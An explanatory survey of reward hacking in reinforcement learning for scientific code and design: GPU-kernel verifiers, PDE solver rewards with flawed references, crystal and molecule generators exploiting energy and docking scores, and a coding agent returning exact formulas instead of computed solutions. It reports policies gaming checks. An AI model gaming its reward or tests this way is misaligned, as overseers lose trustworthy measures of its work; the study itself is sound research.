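Shah and Shrestha avoid part of this dispute by testing yes-or-no properties. Some of their verifier's twelve tests compare numbers within a calculated tolerance, but others check, for instance, whether a kernel gives exactly the same output five times in a row, or whether a second call overwrites the first result. One matrix kernel, with a recorded speedup of 4.04, reused the same memory for every result.

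Their most productive test puts infinities and NaNs into the input. A NaN ("not a number") is what a computer stores for an undefined result such as 0/0. To pass, the output must contain infinities and NaNs in exactly the same places as the reference output.

This test should reject the main numerical exploits described above. A single NaN in a softmax row should make every entry of the output row NaN, but the all-zeros output contains no NaNs, and the chunked softmax produces them in only one chunk. A correct ReLU turns minus infinity into zero, whereas the shortcut returns it unchanged. The kernel that confused rows with columns would still pass, because one NaN makes its average undefined with or without that error.

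Shah and Shrestha ran their tests on 2,638 kernels from a public training dataset whose creators had recorded a speedup for each. Of these, 39.5 percent failed at least one check that needs no tolerance. Without the NaN test, the share is 8.7 percent, mostly kernels that gave different results on repeated runs or didn't run at all.

Researchers disagree about whether mishandling a NaN makes a kernel wrong. Shah and Shrestha say it does, because a NaN signals to engineers that a calculation has failed, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides the failure. Zhang and colleagues consider many differences in NaN handling arguable. For example, a common function for finding the larger of two numbers returns the other number when one is a NaN.

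One kernel that Zhang and colleagues count as an exploit multiplies a long row of numbers in sequence and stops when the running product reaches zero. Zero times any finite number is zero, so stopping early is correct for finite inputs and wrong only if an infinity or NaN comes later. The 39.5 percent figure is therefore better read as a rate of departures from the reference than as a rate of reward hacking.

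The same tests can also serve as a reward. Shah and Shrestha trained a model to edit kernels with GRPO, giving 0 for code that didn't compile, 0.1 for code that failed any test, and between 0.5 and 4.0, depending on speed, for code that passed them all. A wrong kernel, however fast, could outscore a correct one only by passing every test. Of 320 edits, 208 didn't fit the existing code and 37 made the kernel incorrect, which the tests detected. Another 52 passed but didn't make the kernel faster. The model rarely produced working changes, so the experiment shows little about whether a more capable one would learn to pass the tests with wrong kernels.

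## Language models trained to write solvers for differential equations

Most partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or water depth vary in space and time, have no known exact solution. They therefore rarely have a reference like a GPU kernel's reference program, which gives the right answer apart from round-off. A verifier usually has to compare a submission with another approximate solution, which has its own discretization error. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a reward based on such comparisons in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, and they call the method RLVP.

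### The three factors of the reward

The model receives a prompt that states an equation and its boundary conditions and asks for a Python function that solves it. The verifier runs the function on hidden cases with various starting states, coefficients and grids, and computes

reward = validity × exp(−error / 0.05) × exp(−residual loss / 2)

Validity is 1 if the program runs and returns an array of finite numbers with the right shape. Otherwise, validity and the reward are both 0.

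The error is the typical deviation from a reference solution, relative to the size of that solution. An error of 1 percent gives an accuracy factor of 0.82, 5 percent gives 0.37 and 20 percent gives 0.02.

The residual measures how well the returned values satisfy the equation itself. Advection, for example, carries a profile along at a constant speed:

rate of change in time + speed × slope = 0

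The verifier can estimate both terms from neighboring values on the grid and add them to get the residual. Even a good solution leaves a small residual on a finite grid, so RLVP compares the submission's residual with the reference's and doesn't require it to be smaller.

Because the reward factors multiply, a policy can't make up for a wrong answer with code that runs smoothly. Rewards that sum partial credit are easier to exploit, as the team that trained Kevin, a kernel-writing model, found.

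### How an uncertain tolerance yields a smooth reward

The accuracy factor may look arbitrary, but Cai and colleagues derive it from an ordinary pass/fail check. Suppose a verifier draws a new tolerance for every check, from an exponential distribution with mean *T*. The chance that the tolerance is at least as large as a given error is

P(tolerance ≥ error) = exp(−error / *T*)

The submission's chance of passing equals RLVP's accuracy factor. With *T* = 0.05, a program with an error of 1 percent would pass 82 percent of such checks, and RLVP gives it an accuracy factor of 0.82 every time.

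The smooth reward gives the policy more to learn from because it ranks failed programs by their error. With a fixed tolerance of 1 percent, programs with errors of 2 percent and 80 percent both score 0, and if all eight programs in a group fail, GRPO gets no learning signal from them. Lowering *T* makes the smooth reward stricter, until only a perfect match scores above 0, while a large *T* gives nearly full reward to any finite answer. The researchers justify the exponential distribution as the one that assumes least about a positive quantity with a known mean, though other distributions would give different reward curves.

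A drawback of this smoothness is that the reward falls with every deviation from the reference, including those caused by the reference's own error. A fixed tolerance would not penalize such deviations if they were small.

### What training achieved

Cai and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, first on 2,048 examples of solver code from a bank of standard methods and then using GRPO with eight programs per prompt. The training covered eight families of equations, including advection, chemical reactions with diffusion, seepage through porous ground, and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In the final tests, a program passed a case if its error was at most 1 percent.

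The table gives pass@1, the average share of cases that a single program passes.

| Model size | Trained equations, original model | Trained equations, after RLVP | Unseen equations, after teacher code only | Unseen equations, after RLVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 7 billion | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 14 billion | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model from 2025, scored 0.24 on the trained equations. It had to answer in one attempt without running its code, so the comparison is weak evidence about current agents, which can test and revise their programs.

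The gains on the ten unseen equations were uneven. One of these equations combines advection, reaction and diffusion, which each appear in the training equations. After training on only the teacher code, the 7B model (7 billion parameters) solved none of this equation's cases. After RLVP, at least one of its eight programs solved every case, using code that combined methods for the separate effects. The 14B model's pass@8, the share of cases that at least one of eight programs solves, fell from 0.60 to 0.50. On two-dimensional advection, it went from solving every case to solving none. Reinforcement learning apparently made the models more likely to use some useful methods and less likely to use others.

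A separate experiment with the 7B model compared rewarding both validity and accuracy with rewarding validity alone. Pass@1 on the trained equations was 0.71 with the accuracy factor and 0.58 without it, and on unseen equations it was 0.10 with the factor and 0.03 without it. The evidence is modest because each model wrote only eight programs per equation, so the difference on the trained equations is about eight programs out of 64. The run that also included the residual factor scored 0.68, so there is no sign that this factor improved accuracy.

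The validity-only run is also an unplanned test of reward hacking. A function that returns an array of zeros earns the maximum reward in this run, yet more than half of the model's test results were correct. The teacher examples had presumably taught the model to write real solvers, and GRPO can reinforce only what a model already produces. A penalty also discouraged the model from moving far from its state before reinforcement learning.

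### Shortcuts that the reward blocks

A solver that returns all zeros gets almost no reward once the accuracy factor is included, because its relative error of 100 percent makes that factor about 2 × 10⁻⁹. RLVP measures error relative to the solution, unlike the 16-bit kernel checks that accepted zeros.

An array of zeros satisfies the advection equation exactly, because its derivatives in time and space are zero, but it does not match the initial profile. A reward based only on a small residual would therefore favor it over a real solution. RLVP compares the residual with the reference's, so a solver gains nothing from making it artificially small, and the accuracy factor penalizes the wrong profile.

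Hidden cases prevent the model from storing answers, but it may still be able to derive them from the task. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) documents this shortcut in an agent based on GPT-5.2. Linghu and Wang built most of their 290 tasks by choosing a solution first and deriving the rest of the problem from it, which let the agent work backward to the formula. Of the agent's 1,162 passing programs, 125 returned the exact solution instead of a computed one. The original prompt didn't forbid this. When a new prompt did, every passing program solved its equation numerically, and 107 of the 125 runs that had used the shortcut still passed.

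RLVP's starting states are hidden, so there is no such formula to recover. Advection has an exact solution, which is to shift the starting profile, but a program that does this solves the equation for every starting profile.

The hidden cases also have to differ in ways that a program can't handle by adjusting a stored solution. Linghu and Wang wrote test programs that stored one solution and scaled and shifted it. These passed every time when only the strength of the source, the boundary value or the grid changed, but failed every time when a coefficient, the direction of flow or the shape of the domain changed. In RLVP's seepage problem, doubling the source doubles the solution, so varying the source alone would not expose a stored solution. RLVP also varies the permeability of the ground, which does expose one.

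### A copied error beats the exact solution

None of these safeguards helps if the reference is inaccurate. In an advection problem, for example, the starting profile sin(2πx) might move right at speed 1 across a periodic domain with a grid spacing of 0.01. After one unit of time, the wave should be back where it started, at its full height.

First-order upwind is a simple method that updates each value from its neighbor on the side the flow comes from:

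new u_j = u_j − C (u_j − u_{j−1})

C is the Courant number, the fraction of a cell that the wave crosses in one time step. With C = 0.5, each new value is the average of the old value and its left neighbor. This moves the wave half a cell to the right, as it should, but it also blurs the wave. The effect is like adding diffusion with a coefficient of

speed × spacing × (1 − C) / 2 = 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0025

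Over one unit of time, diffusion of this strength multiplies the height of the wave by

exp(−0.0025 × (2π)²) ≈ 0.906

If this blurred wave is the reference, the exact solution, whose height is 1, has an error of 0.094/0.906, or about 10 percent. The table compares four submissions using RLVP's accuracy factor.

| Submission | True error | Error against the reference | Accuracy factor |
|---|---|---|---|
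| Exact solution | 0% | 10.4% | 0.13 |
| Upwind, spacing 0.005 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 0.36 |
| Upwind, spacing 0.01 (copies the reference) | 9.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Upwind, spacing 0.02 | 17.9% | 9.4% | 0.15 |

The copy gets the full score, and even the coarsest program, with a true error of 18 percent, scores higher than the exact solution. In its final tests, RLVP divides the error by the difference between the solution's highest and lowest values. By that measure, the exact solution's error is 3.7 percent and its factor is 0.48, but it still fails the 1 percent test.

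A small reference error can matter too. If seven programs solve the equation exactly but differ from the reference by 0.1 percent, each gets a factor of 0.98. An eighth program that copies the reference's scheme gets 1. Under the standard GRPO formula, the eighth program's advantage is +2.65, the same as if the other seven had scored 0.

A finer reference reverses the ranking. With a spacing of 0.001, the reference wave keeps 99 percent of its height. The exact solution's factor rises to 0.82, and the factor for the program with a spacing of 0.01 falls to 0.18. Another option is to ignore any deviation smaller than the reference's estimated error. In the first example, all four submissions would then rank equally, which is fair to the exact solution but gives the policy no extra reward for producing it.

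### Solvers that moved toward a flawed reference

The search system in *PDE-SHARP* (Fazliani and Udell, 2025) had language models with fixed weights write solvers and revise them after receiving their errors against a public dataset. For advection, the models began with the exact formula, but the dataset's reference solutions came from a finite-volume method, which tracks the flow between grid cells. The error stayed near 0.001. The models then switched to a second-order finite-volume method, closer to the one used for the references, and the best version reached an error of 0.0005. Without the error feedback, they kept the exact formula.

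Fazliani and Udell present this as a useful ability to adapt to the data. It is useful for reproducing the dataset, but not for solving the equation. They also describe the earlier programs as only first-order accurate on the grid, so some of the 0.001 may have been genuine error.

Linghu and Wang report a more extreme case, in which a sign error made the reference disagree with the equation in the prompt. Two programs solved the stated equation and failed, with errors of about 200 percent. In two other runs, the prompt also contained the expected solution, and the programs passed by solving the equation that this solution satisfied.

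The same problem affects neural networks that imitate solvers. According to *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025), a network trained on a coarse solver's output can become more accurate than the solver, and a test against a flawed reference may then penalize the improvement.

### Where RLVP's references came from

The appendices of the RLVP paper describe how the researchers checked the teacher programs, but don't name the program that produced the reference for each equation. The checks included refining the grid, solving problems with known answers, and comparing results with published solutions. Cai and colleagues consider this adequate for their purpose and mention more finely resolved references as a possible extension.

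Published solutions can also have numerical errors. RLVP's comparison uses *PDEBENCH* (2022), a public collection of simulated solutions. For Darcy flow, the equation for steady seepage through porous ground, *PDEBENCH* ran a time-dependent version of the equation until the solution settled, instead of solving the steady equation directly. *CAE-Bench* (2026) recomputed the Darcy solution because the dataset contains only states at finite times.

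RLVP's Darcy results are suspiciously accurate. With the best of eight programs taken for each case, the median error was 3.85 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the 3B and 7B models and exactly zero for the 14B model. The teachers' discretization can't come that close to the true solution. On a test problem with a known answer, its error on a 32 by 32 grid was about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Agreement to 14 digits or more therefore suggests that the trained models' programs and the reference solve the same discretized equations.

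Two other facts support this inference. All eight Darcy teachers use the same discretization and differ only in how they solve the resulting linear equations. Linghu and Wang also found 24 programs that matched a numerical reference to within 10⁻¹⁰, and traced the agreement to equivalent discretized equations. The 14B model's zero suggests an even closer copy, because two methods for solving the same linear equations usually differ in the last digits.

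### Two boundaries that don't match the stated problem

The best Darcy program from the 7B model, which the paper prints in full, also suggests that the references have a misplaced boundary. The solution should be zero at the edges of a square of width 1. The program divides the square into N cells per side, each 1/N wide, but puts the zero values a full cell width beyond the outermost grid points. The zeros on opposite sides are therefore N + 1 cell widths apart, so for N = 32 the square is effectively 33/32 wide. If the ground is uniform, the peak of the solution grows with the square of the width, so it is about 6 percent too high for N = 32 and about 4 percent too high for N = 48, RLVP's other grid size.

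This program agrees with the references almost perfectly, so the references presumably have the same boundary. If so, a program with its boundary in the right place would fail the 1 percent test. The scores of the six general-purpose models in the comparison fit this explanation. None passed any Darcy case, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B returned valid output every time. These two models had the same median error, 0.108, as if both had used a different grid convention. The paper's example prompt for Darcy flow doesn't state where the grid points lie.

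Linghu and Wang found a similar mistake in their own benchmark. On L-shaped domains, they had set the boundary values one grid point too far inside, which made the references 3.5 to 4.1 percent too small. Their tolerance for these problems was 10 percent, so correcting the references did not change any verdicts. Under RLVP's formula, an error of 4 percent would reduce a correct program's accuracy factor to 0.45.

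A second RLVP program appears to solve a different problem from the one in the paper. Diffusion–sorption describes a dissolved substance spreading through soil that absorbs part of it. The paper specifies zero slope at the right-hand end, so nothing should leave there. A program can enforce this by setting the value just beyond the end equal to the last value inside. The 7B model's printed program instead sets it to the local slope times a diffusion coefficient of at most 0.0015. This value is usually close to zero, so the substance drains out. Yet the program's median error against the reference solutions is only 0.0003, which suggests that they follow the same rule. Five of the six general-purpose models passed no cases of this equation.

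If these inferences are right, the verifier accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones. Cai and colleagues report no exploits. The models probably learned both boundary rules from the teacher programs, not by searching for weaknesses in the reward, but reinforcement learning would still have strengthened those rules.

The two equations account for only part of the trained models' lead. Without them, the 7B model's average pass@1 falls from 0.68 to 0.65, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rises from 0.24 to 0.32.

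## Crystals and molecules scored by computed energies

Programs that compute the energy of a crystal or a molecule tend to be less accurate for materials unlike those their developers tested. Rewarding a policy for new materials encourages it to generate materials of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a crystal generator on a series of rewards, mostly based on computed energy. The generator exploited five of these rewards before the researchers found one that it did not exploit.

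### How a crystal gets its score

The policy is OMatG, a neural network that isn't a language model. It starts from randomly placed atoms of undetermined type. Over 63 small steps, it moves the atoms, reshapes the unit cell (the box of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal) and picks an element for each atom. GRPO trains the network using groups of 16 crystals.

Scoring a crystal takes three steps:

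1. A program relaxes the crystal, shifting its atoms and cell toward lower energy in up to 100 small moves. The energies and forces come from UMA, a machine-learned potential. Such a potential is a neural network that imitates density functional theory (DFT), a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation.
2. The program looks up known materials made of the same elements and finds the lowest energy the atoms could reach by forming those materials instead. Plotted against composition, these lowest energies trace out the convex hull.
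3. The program subtracts the hull energy from the crystal's energy. The result is the energy above the hull, in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

When a crystal's energy above the hull is zero, no known alternative has lower energy. A crystal slightly above the hull can still exist, as diamond does. LeMat-GenBench, the benchmark in this study, counts crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull as metastable. It takes 2,500 crystals from a generator and reports mSUN, the share that are metastable, unique within the set, and novel (matching none of about 5.3 million structures in a database).

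### A hull with missing competitors

An invented example with two elements, A and B, shows how the score depends on the list of known materials. The pure elements have an energy of zero, and the candidate, A₃B, has an energy of −0.15 eV per atom.

If the list contains only the pure elements, the hull is at zero and the candidate is 0.15 below it. Now add a compound AB at −0.40. The four atoms of A₃B could form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over, with an average energy of

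(2 × −0.40 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.20

The candidate is now 0.05 above the hull. Add another compound, A₂B, at −0.36. The four atoms could form one unit of A₂B and leave one atom of A:

(3 × −0.36 + 1 × 0) / 4 = −0.27

| Known materials | Hull energy at A₃B | Candidate's energy above the hull | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | −0.15 | Stable |
| A, B, AB | −0.20 | 0.05 | Metastable |
| A, B, AB, A₂B | −0.27 | 0.12 | Rejected |

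The candidate and its computed energy are the same in every row. Adding a material to the list can lower the hull but never raise it, so a missing material can only make a candidate look more stable than it is. The scores in the AlphaEvolve work were conservative instead, because numerical error could only lower them. A more accurate energy calculation for A₃B wouldn't fix the problem, because the error is in the list.

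### From fluorides to repacked metals

The earliest reward scored how little a crystal moved during relaxation, without using its energy. The generator produced crystals that barely moved but had implausible energies.

Prakash and colleagues then rewarded crystals for low formation energy, which is a crystal's energy relative to its pure elements. Over 350 rounds of training, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14 to 91 percent. Fluorides bind strongly, and the median formation energy reached −2.31 eV per atom. But the median crystal was still 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, because other compounds of the same elements bind even more strongly.

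The next reward was the distance below the hull, with no upper limit. In the invented example, A₃B would earn 0.15 if the list held only the pure elements, more than the 0 earned by a crystal exactly on a complete hull. The generator drifted to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions. UMA's predicted energies put these far below the hull, partly because the predictions were wrong and partly because the list held few competitors. The researchers removed the incentive to go further below the hull by giving every crystal on or below it the same top score of 0. Above the hull, the score falls by 1 for each eV per atom, down to −1.

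Even with this cap, a crystal can reach the top score most easily when it has few known competitors. The generator moved toward such compounds of oxygen and fluorine, and the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11 to 59 percent. A penalty for departing from the pretrained generator's choice of elements didn't stop this shift.

Withholding credit where the hull is sparse did stop it. If a crystal's elements have fewer than 12 known materials on or very near the hull, its advantage is set to zero and it is left out of the group average. The researchers call this abstention, because a stability claim against so few competitors is unreliable but may still be right. With this rule, the fluorine share on held-out tests fell from 12 to 7 percent. The median crystal had about 32 known competitors, versus 3 in the run without it.

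Abstention made the fifth exploit possible. During training, the share of crystals on sparse hulls rose from 19 to 58 percent, and almost all of the increase came from single-element crystals. One was magnesium in a cubic packing. Magnesium normally has a hexagonal packing, but the cubic one has nearly the same energy, so it passes as metastable. It also passes as novel if no structure in the database matches it, though a chemist would hardly call it a new material.

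Prakash and colleagues think the drift occurs because the reward never penalizes a crystal on a sparse hull, however poor the crystal is. A variant of the reward supports this explanation. When they gave every crystal on a sparse hull the worst stability score instead of abstaining, only one of the 841 crystals that met the benchmark's criteria was a single-element crystal. Their final reward is narrower. It gives single-element crystals the worst stability score and still abstains on other crystals on sparse hulls.

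### With and without the penalty

The final reward also includes a bonus for novel and unique crystals and two terms that discourage repetition. The table compares training with different parts of this reward. The last column is calculated from the published shares of crystals on sparse hulls.

| Training reward | mSUN crystals out of 2,500 | Single-element crystals among them | On hulls with at least 12 competitors |
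|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained generator) | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | about 263 |
| Final reward without the single-element penalty | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | about 344 |
| Final reward without the novelty bonus | 982 (39.3%) | 20 | about 844 |
| Final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | about 871 |
| Worst stability score for all sparse hulls | 841 (33.6%) | 1 | about 811 |

Without the single-element penalty, the benchmark score nearly tripled, but more than half of the counted crystals were repacked elements. The number on well-referenced hulls rose by less than a third. This problem wasn't apparent from the 37.6 percent score alone. The same problem affected the evaluation code of MatterGen, another crystal generator. When the researchers ran 20 of the repacked elements through it, 16 counted as stable, unique and novel.

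Training can make this exploit common even in a model where it was almost absent. A second version of OMatG, pretrained on about 20 times as much data, initially produced no single-element crystals that met the mSUN criteria. After training without the penalty, it produced 104 per 1,000.

The exploit also depends on what the policy is free to change. Chemeleon2, another generator trained with reinforcement learning, chooses elements through a fixed decoder that rarely produces a pure element, and single-element crystals made up 1 percent of its mSUN set. OMatG picks elements directly, and when it was trained with Chemeleon2's reward, the share was 7.5 percent. A loophole in a reward can therefore stay unused until someone uses that reward to train a more flexible policy.

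### How much of the gain is real

The reward and the benchmark share components, and Prakash and colleagues warn readers to interpret the results accordingly. UMA supplies the energies in the reward and is also one of the benchmark's three potentials, two of which must agree. The reward and the benchmark both compare crystals with hulls built from the same reference data. The novelty bonus also rewards two of the three properties that mSUN measures.

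To estimate the effect of that last overlap, the researchers trained the generator without the novelty bonus. It still reached 39.3 percent, up from 13.4 percent before training, so about 80 percent of the full gain doesn't depend on the bonus. The rest of the gain also seems to warrant caution, because only about 27 of the 156 mSUN crystals added with the bonus in the table were on well-referenced hulls. The stability of the others is hard to judge.

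The same applies to the comparison with Chemeleon2, which scored 36.6 percent with its own reward. OMatG leads by 223 crystals in total, but by about 28 among those with well-referenced hulls. Each model was trained only once, so a difference of 28 may be due to chance.

Two controls suggest that selection alone doesn't explain the improvement over the pretrained generator. The researchers drew 47,795 crystals from the pretrained generator and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. Only 7.7 percent met the mSUN criteria, because most of the selected crystals were already known. When training could move atoms but not change elements, 9.8 percent of crystals met the criteria, although this training used only the stability part of the reward.

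The gain is in metastable crystals, though. The number of unique and novel crystals that met the benchmark's stricter standard of full stability went from 8 before training to 7 after. The share of crystals that passed basic structural checks fell from 94.1 to 69.8 percent.

DFT was the only check not used in any reward. Prakash and colleagues used it to recalculate 67 crystals from several training runs and the pretrained generator, all on well-referenced hulls. DFT and UMA agreed on whether the crystal was metastable in 63 cases, and their energies above the hull differed by 0.016 eV per atom on average. In one of those 63 cases, both methods classified the crystal as too unstable, so DFT confirmed 62 of the 66 crystals that UMA classified as metastable.

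In all four disagreements, UMA overestimated the crystal's stability. Selecting for high scores would produce errors in this direction, as with the 10,000 simulated brackets, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern. The high rate of agreement is good evidence that errors in UMA don't explain most of the gain on well-referenced hulls.

DFT and UMA also agreed on 19 of 21 crystals on sparse hulls, but this is little evidence that those crystals are stable, because the DFT hull uses the same list of materials and so lacks the same competitors. In the invented example, DFT could confirm that A₃B has an energy of −0.15 without showing that A₂B exists. Prakash and colleagues therefore treat crystals on sparse hulls as candidates and recommend computing the missing competitors before calling one a discovery.

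### Molecules that dock too well

Drug designers had met a similar problem earlier. A docking program places a small molecule in a protein's pocket and estimates how strongly the two would bind, with more negative scores indicating stronger binding. In *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers*, Ghugare, Miret and colleagues (2023) trained policies to write molecules as text, using docking scores for five proteins as the reward. One of their three types of neural network earned unusually high rewards by writing long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms, which the docking program scored very well even though they are chemically trivial and useless as drugs.

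The researchers then switched to a reward from earlier work that adds two estimates, one of how drug-like a molecule is (from 0 to 1) and one of how hard it is to make (from 1 to 10):

reward = (−docking score / 20) × drug-likeness × (10 − difficulty) / 9

At first this seemed to work. With a budget of 25,000 different molecules, the policies wrote more sensible molecules but improved little on what they had produced before training. Ghugare and colleagues suspected that the policies might have trained too little, so they repeated the experiment with ten times the budget. All the policies improved considerably, and those pretrained on three of the five datasets learned to write unrealistic molecules with docking scores below −20. A reward may therefore look robust after a short training run only because the policy has not searched long enough to find its flaws.

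The extra terms probably weren't enough because drug-likeness and ease of synthesis can each contribute a factor of at most 1, while the docking factor has no upper limit. A plausible molecule with a docking score of −10, a drug-likeness of 0.8 and a synthesis difficulty of 3 gets a reward of 0.5 × 0.8 × 7/9 = 0.31. An implausible molecule with a docking score of −25, half the drug-likeness and the same difficulty gets 1.25 × 0.4 × 7/9 = 0.39. Giving no extra credit for docking scores beyond −12 would reduce the second reward to 0.19. This cap would work like the one at the convex hull, and judging by the crystal study, a policy might then exploit another weakness.

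### A training run without observed hacking

In *SciDesignBench*, by contrast, van Dijk and Vrkic (2026) "did not observe reward hacking". They present 520 design tasks in 14 scientific fields and use simulators from three of them to train a language model with eight billion parameters. The model learned to adjust a drug's molecular properties, plan doses, and modify molecules so that they dock better. After supervised training on worked examples, GRPO raised its success rate on docking from 42 to 59 percent.

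Training was fairly short. The first two tasks ran for 800 steps, with 32 designs per goal in each group, and the run on molecular properties took about two and a half hours. The tasks also left less room for exploits than those in the 2023 study. The docking model mostly modified an existing molecule and had to keep properties such as weight within limits, which a long chain of atoms would soon exceed. For molecular properties, the reward was mainly a fixed number of points for each target met, so overshooting a target earned nothing extra. However, the docking reward included a continuous bonus for stronger binding, the kind of term that Ghugare and colleagues' policies exploited.

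As evidence, van Dijk and Vrkic report that the model's molecules were chemically valid and drug-like. This would probably rule out carbon–nitrogen chains, but it wouldn't reveal an ordinary-looking molecule whose docking score is wrong. They also tested the model regularly on new goals, which guards against memorized answers, but the same simulator scored those tests, so an exploit would have counted as a success. A stronger test would be to calculate the binding strength of the winning molecules with a more accurate method.

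The model's results offer some indirect evidence that it had not found a powerful exploit. It solved none of the hardest docking tasks and still performed worse than the best general-purpose model, whereas a policy with such an exploit would probably have scored much higher.

Solving a simplified scientific model exactly removes numerical error but leaves model-form error, which a policy can exploit just as well. This makes a broader claim in the paper harder to accept. The paper divides simulators into those that are mathematically exact, those that solve a simplified scientific model exactly, and those based on patterns in data. It claims that the reward is trustworthy for the first two groups and that reward hacking is a risk only in the third. Docking belongs to the second group, and the 2023 policies exploited it.

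One of the successes shown in the paper also depended on a tolerance. The task required a molecule with a weight of at most 370.4 and a fat-solubility score of at most 4.20. The model's molecule exceeded both limits, at 387.2 and 4.30. The benchmark's feedback rules allow 10 percent slack on such limits, which would explain why the molecule passed. A single example can't show whether training made such near misses more common.

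### Correct answers with bad chemistry

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe a milder problem in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They used GRPO to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter language model, on 640,730 chemistry problems, most of which a program could check by fixed rules. On some open-ended tasks, the model gave answers that passed the verifier but contained undesirable molecular substructures.

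The researchers removed these answers from the training examples for the next stage. Undesirable substructures appeared again during the final round of reinforcement learning, because the filtering had changed the examples the model imitated but not the reward. The researchers therefore added a bonus for molecule quality in the last steps of that round. The paper doesn't describe these answers as exploits. Since the molecules did meet the conditions in the question, the problem is better seen as a gap in the reward than as an error in a simulator.

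Learned models checked the answers to more than a quarter of the problems. In one task, ether0 had to propose a reaction that makes a given molecule from ingredients a chemist can buy. A proposal counted as correct if the Molecular Transformer, an earlier neural network, predicted that the reaction would produce that molecule.

This judge was often wrong. On Narayanan and colleagues' test of predicting reaction products, the Molecular Transformer was right 64.1 percent of the time, while ether0 reached 70 percent after 46,000 examples. A policy can therefore predict reactions more accurately than its judge and still be rewarded only for those the judge accepts. Where the two disagree, training would favor the judge's mistakes, much as a differential-equation solver gets more reward for copying a flawed reference than for being right. This is an inference from the test scores, and the judge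 may be more reliable on the reactions that ether0 proposes than on the test set.

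## Genetic circuits ranked by a cheap simulator

Nobody knows the best crystal that Prakash and colleagues' generator could have found, so the loss caused by its flawed rewards can't be measured. Calculating such a loss exactly requires scoring every possible design with both the simulator that supplies the reward and a more detailed one. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) did this for 21,362 small genetic circuits.

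### Gates made of DNA

A genetic circuit is a stretch of DNA that makes a cell follow a logical rule, such as glowing only when two chemicals are both present. It is built from gates. In a NOT gate, the input switches on the gene for a repressor, a protein that shuts off the gate's output. A NOR gate has two inputs, and either can shut off the output. Shin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Programming Escherichia coli to function as a digital display*, put circuits of these gates into seven strains of bacteria, which together displayed the digits 0 to 9 as a pocket calculator does.

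Real gates are never completely on or off. Shin and colleagues describe a gate's output with the formula

output = min + (max − min) × K^n / (K^n + input^n)

K is the input at which the output is halfway between its extremes, and n determines how sharply the output falls as the input rises. Two of the 18 gates have the same K, 0.12, but when the input rises from 0.01 to 1, one gate's output falls from 7.1 to 0.0105, a factor of about 680, while the other's falls from 4.5 to 0.46, a factor of about 10. Since 0.46 is above K for 17 of the 18 gates, the second gate's "off" output would count as "on" for almost any gate that receives it as input.

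Both are NOT gates, so a check of the circuit's logic can't tell them apart. Choosing between them takes a simulator.

### Five ways to score a circuit

Flynn's five simulator levels score the same circuit using published measurements of its gates.

| Level | What it scores | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Share of input combinations that give the right true-or-false output | 0.4 |
| Average cell | Lowest "on" output divided by highest "off" output, in powers of ten | 1 |
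| Cell variation | Gap between the average "on" and "off" outputs, minus the spread of each among cells | 67 |
| Growth | Growth rate in the worst input state, relative to cells without the circuit's burden | 2.2 |
| Speed | How quickly the output responds when the input changes | about 500 |

The average-cell simulation is the fast simulator that supplies the reward. The three levels below it in the table are references, as is a second measure of cell variation that ignores whether "on" is higher or lower than "off". Times are multiples of the average-cell simulation's run time, and the last one comes from a separate timing test.

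At the logic level, every valid choice of gates tied for the top score in all the cases Flynn tested, with up to 4,845 designs in a single tie. To prevent reward hacking, Flynn's earlier *GenCircuit-RL* trained language models with a reward that multiplies five checks, from whether the code runs to whether the circuit functions. Like RLVP's multiplied reward, this gives no credit to wrong code that merely runs, but it can't rank two circuits that pass every check. On tasks that test only logic, a circuit with a leaky gate therefore gets the same reward as one with a good gate.

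### Fidelity regret in four designs

Fidelity regret is the reference quality that a designer gives up by trusting the cheap simulator:

fidelity regret = best reference score available − reference score of the cheap simulator's top design

The table gives four invented designs, with growth and cell variation as two possible references.

| Design | Cheap score | Growth | Cell variation |
|---|---|---|---|
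| A | 2.9 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

The cheap simulator ranks A first. A's growth score is 0.55 and the best is C's 0.95, so the regret for growth is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. To compare references with different units, Flynn divides the regret by the range of reference scores, here 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The normalized regret is 0.8, on a scale from 0 if the top-ranked design is the best to 1 if it is the worst.

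For cell variation, B has the best score, 2.3. The regret is 0.2 and the range is 2.0, so the normalized regret is 0.1. The simulator picks the same design in both cases, so its regret depends on which physical quantity the designer cares about.

Normalizing regret can make a trivial loss look serious if all designs score about the same. In one of Flynn's cases, the normalized regret for speed was 0.870, but the low-compute simulator's top-ranked circuit was only about 22 percent slower than the fastest one.

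### Regret across five gate libraries

Flynn used five published gate libraries for *E. coli*, yeast and a human gut bacterium. Each design combines three or four gates from one library in one of two layouts. There are 72 cells, each a combination of library, layout, circuit size and one of the four references. Normalized regret averaged 0.369 across the cells. It was at least 0.5 in 25 cells and zero in six.

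For the two measures of cell variation, the median regrets were 0.195 and 0.241, and in the median cell the low-compute simulator's pick scored better than about 93 percent of designs. For growth, the median regret was 0.467, and the pick scored better than only 55 percent of designs, little more than a random choice would. The yeast library had an average regret of 0.113 for cell variation and 0.801 for growth.

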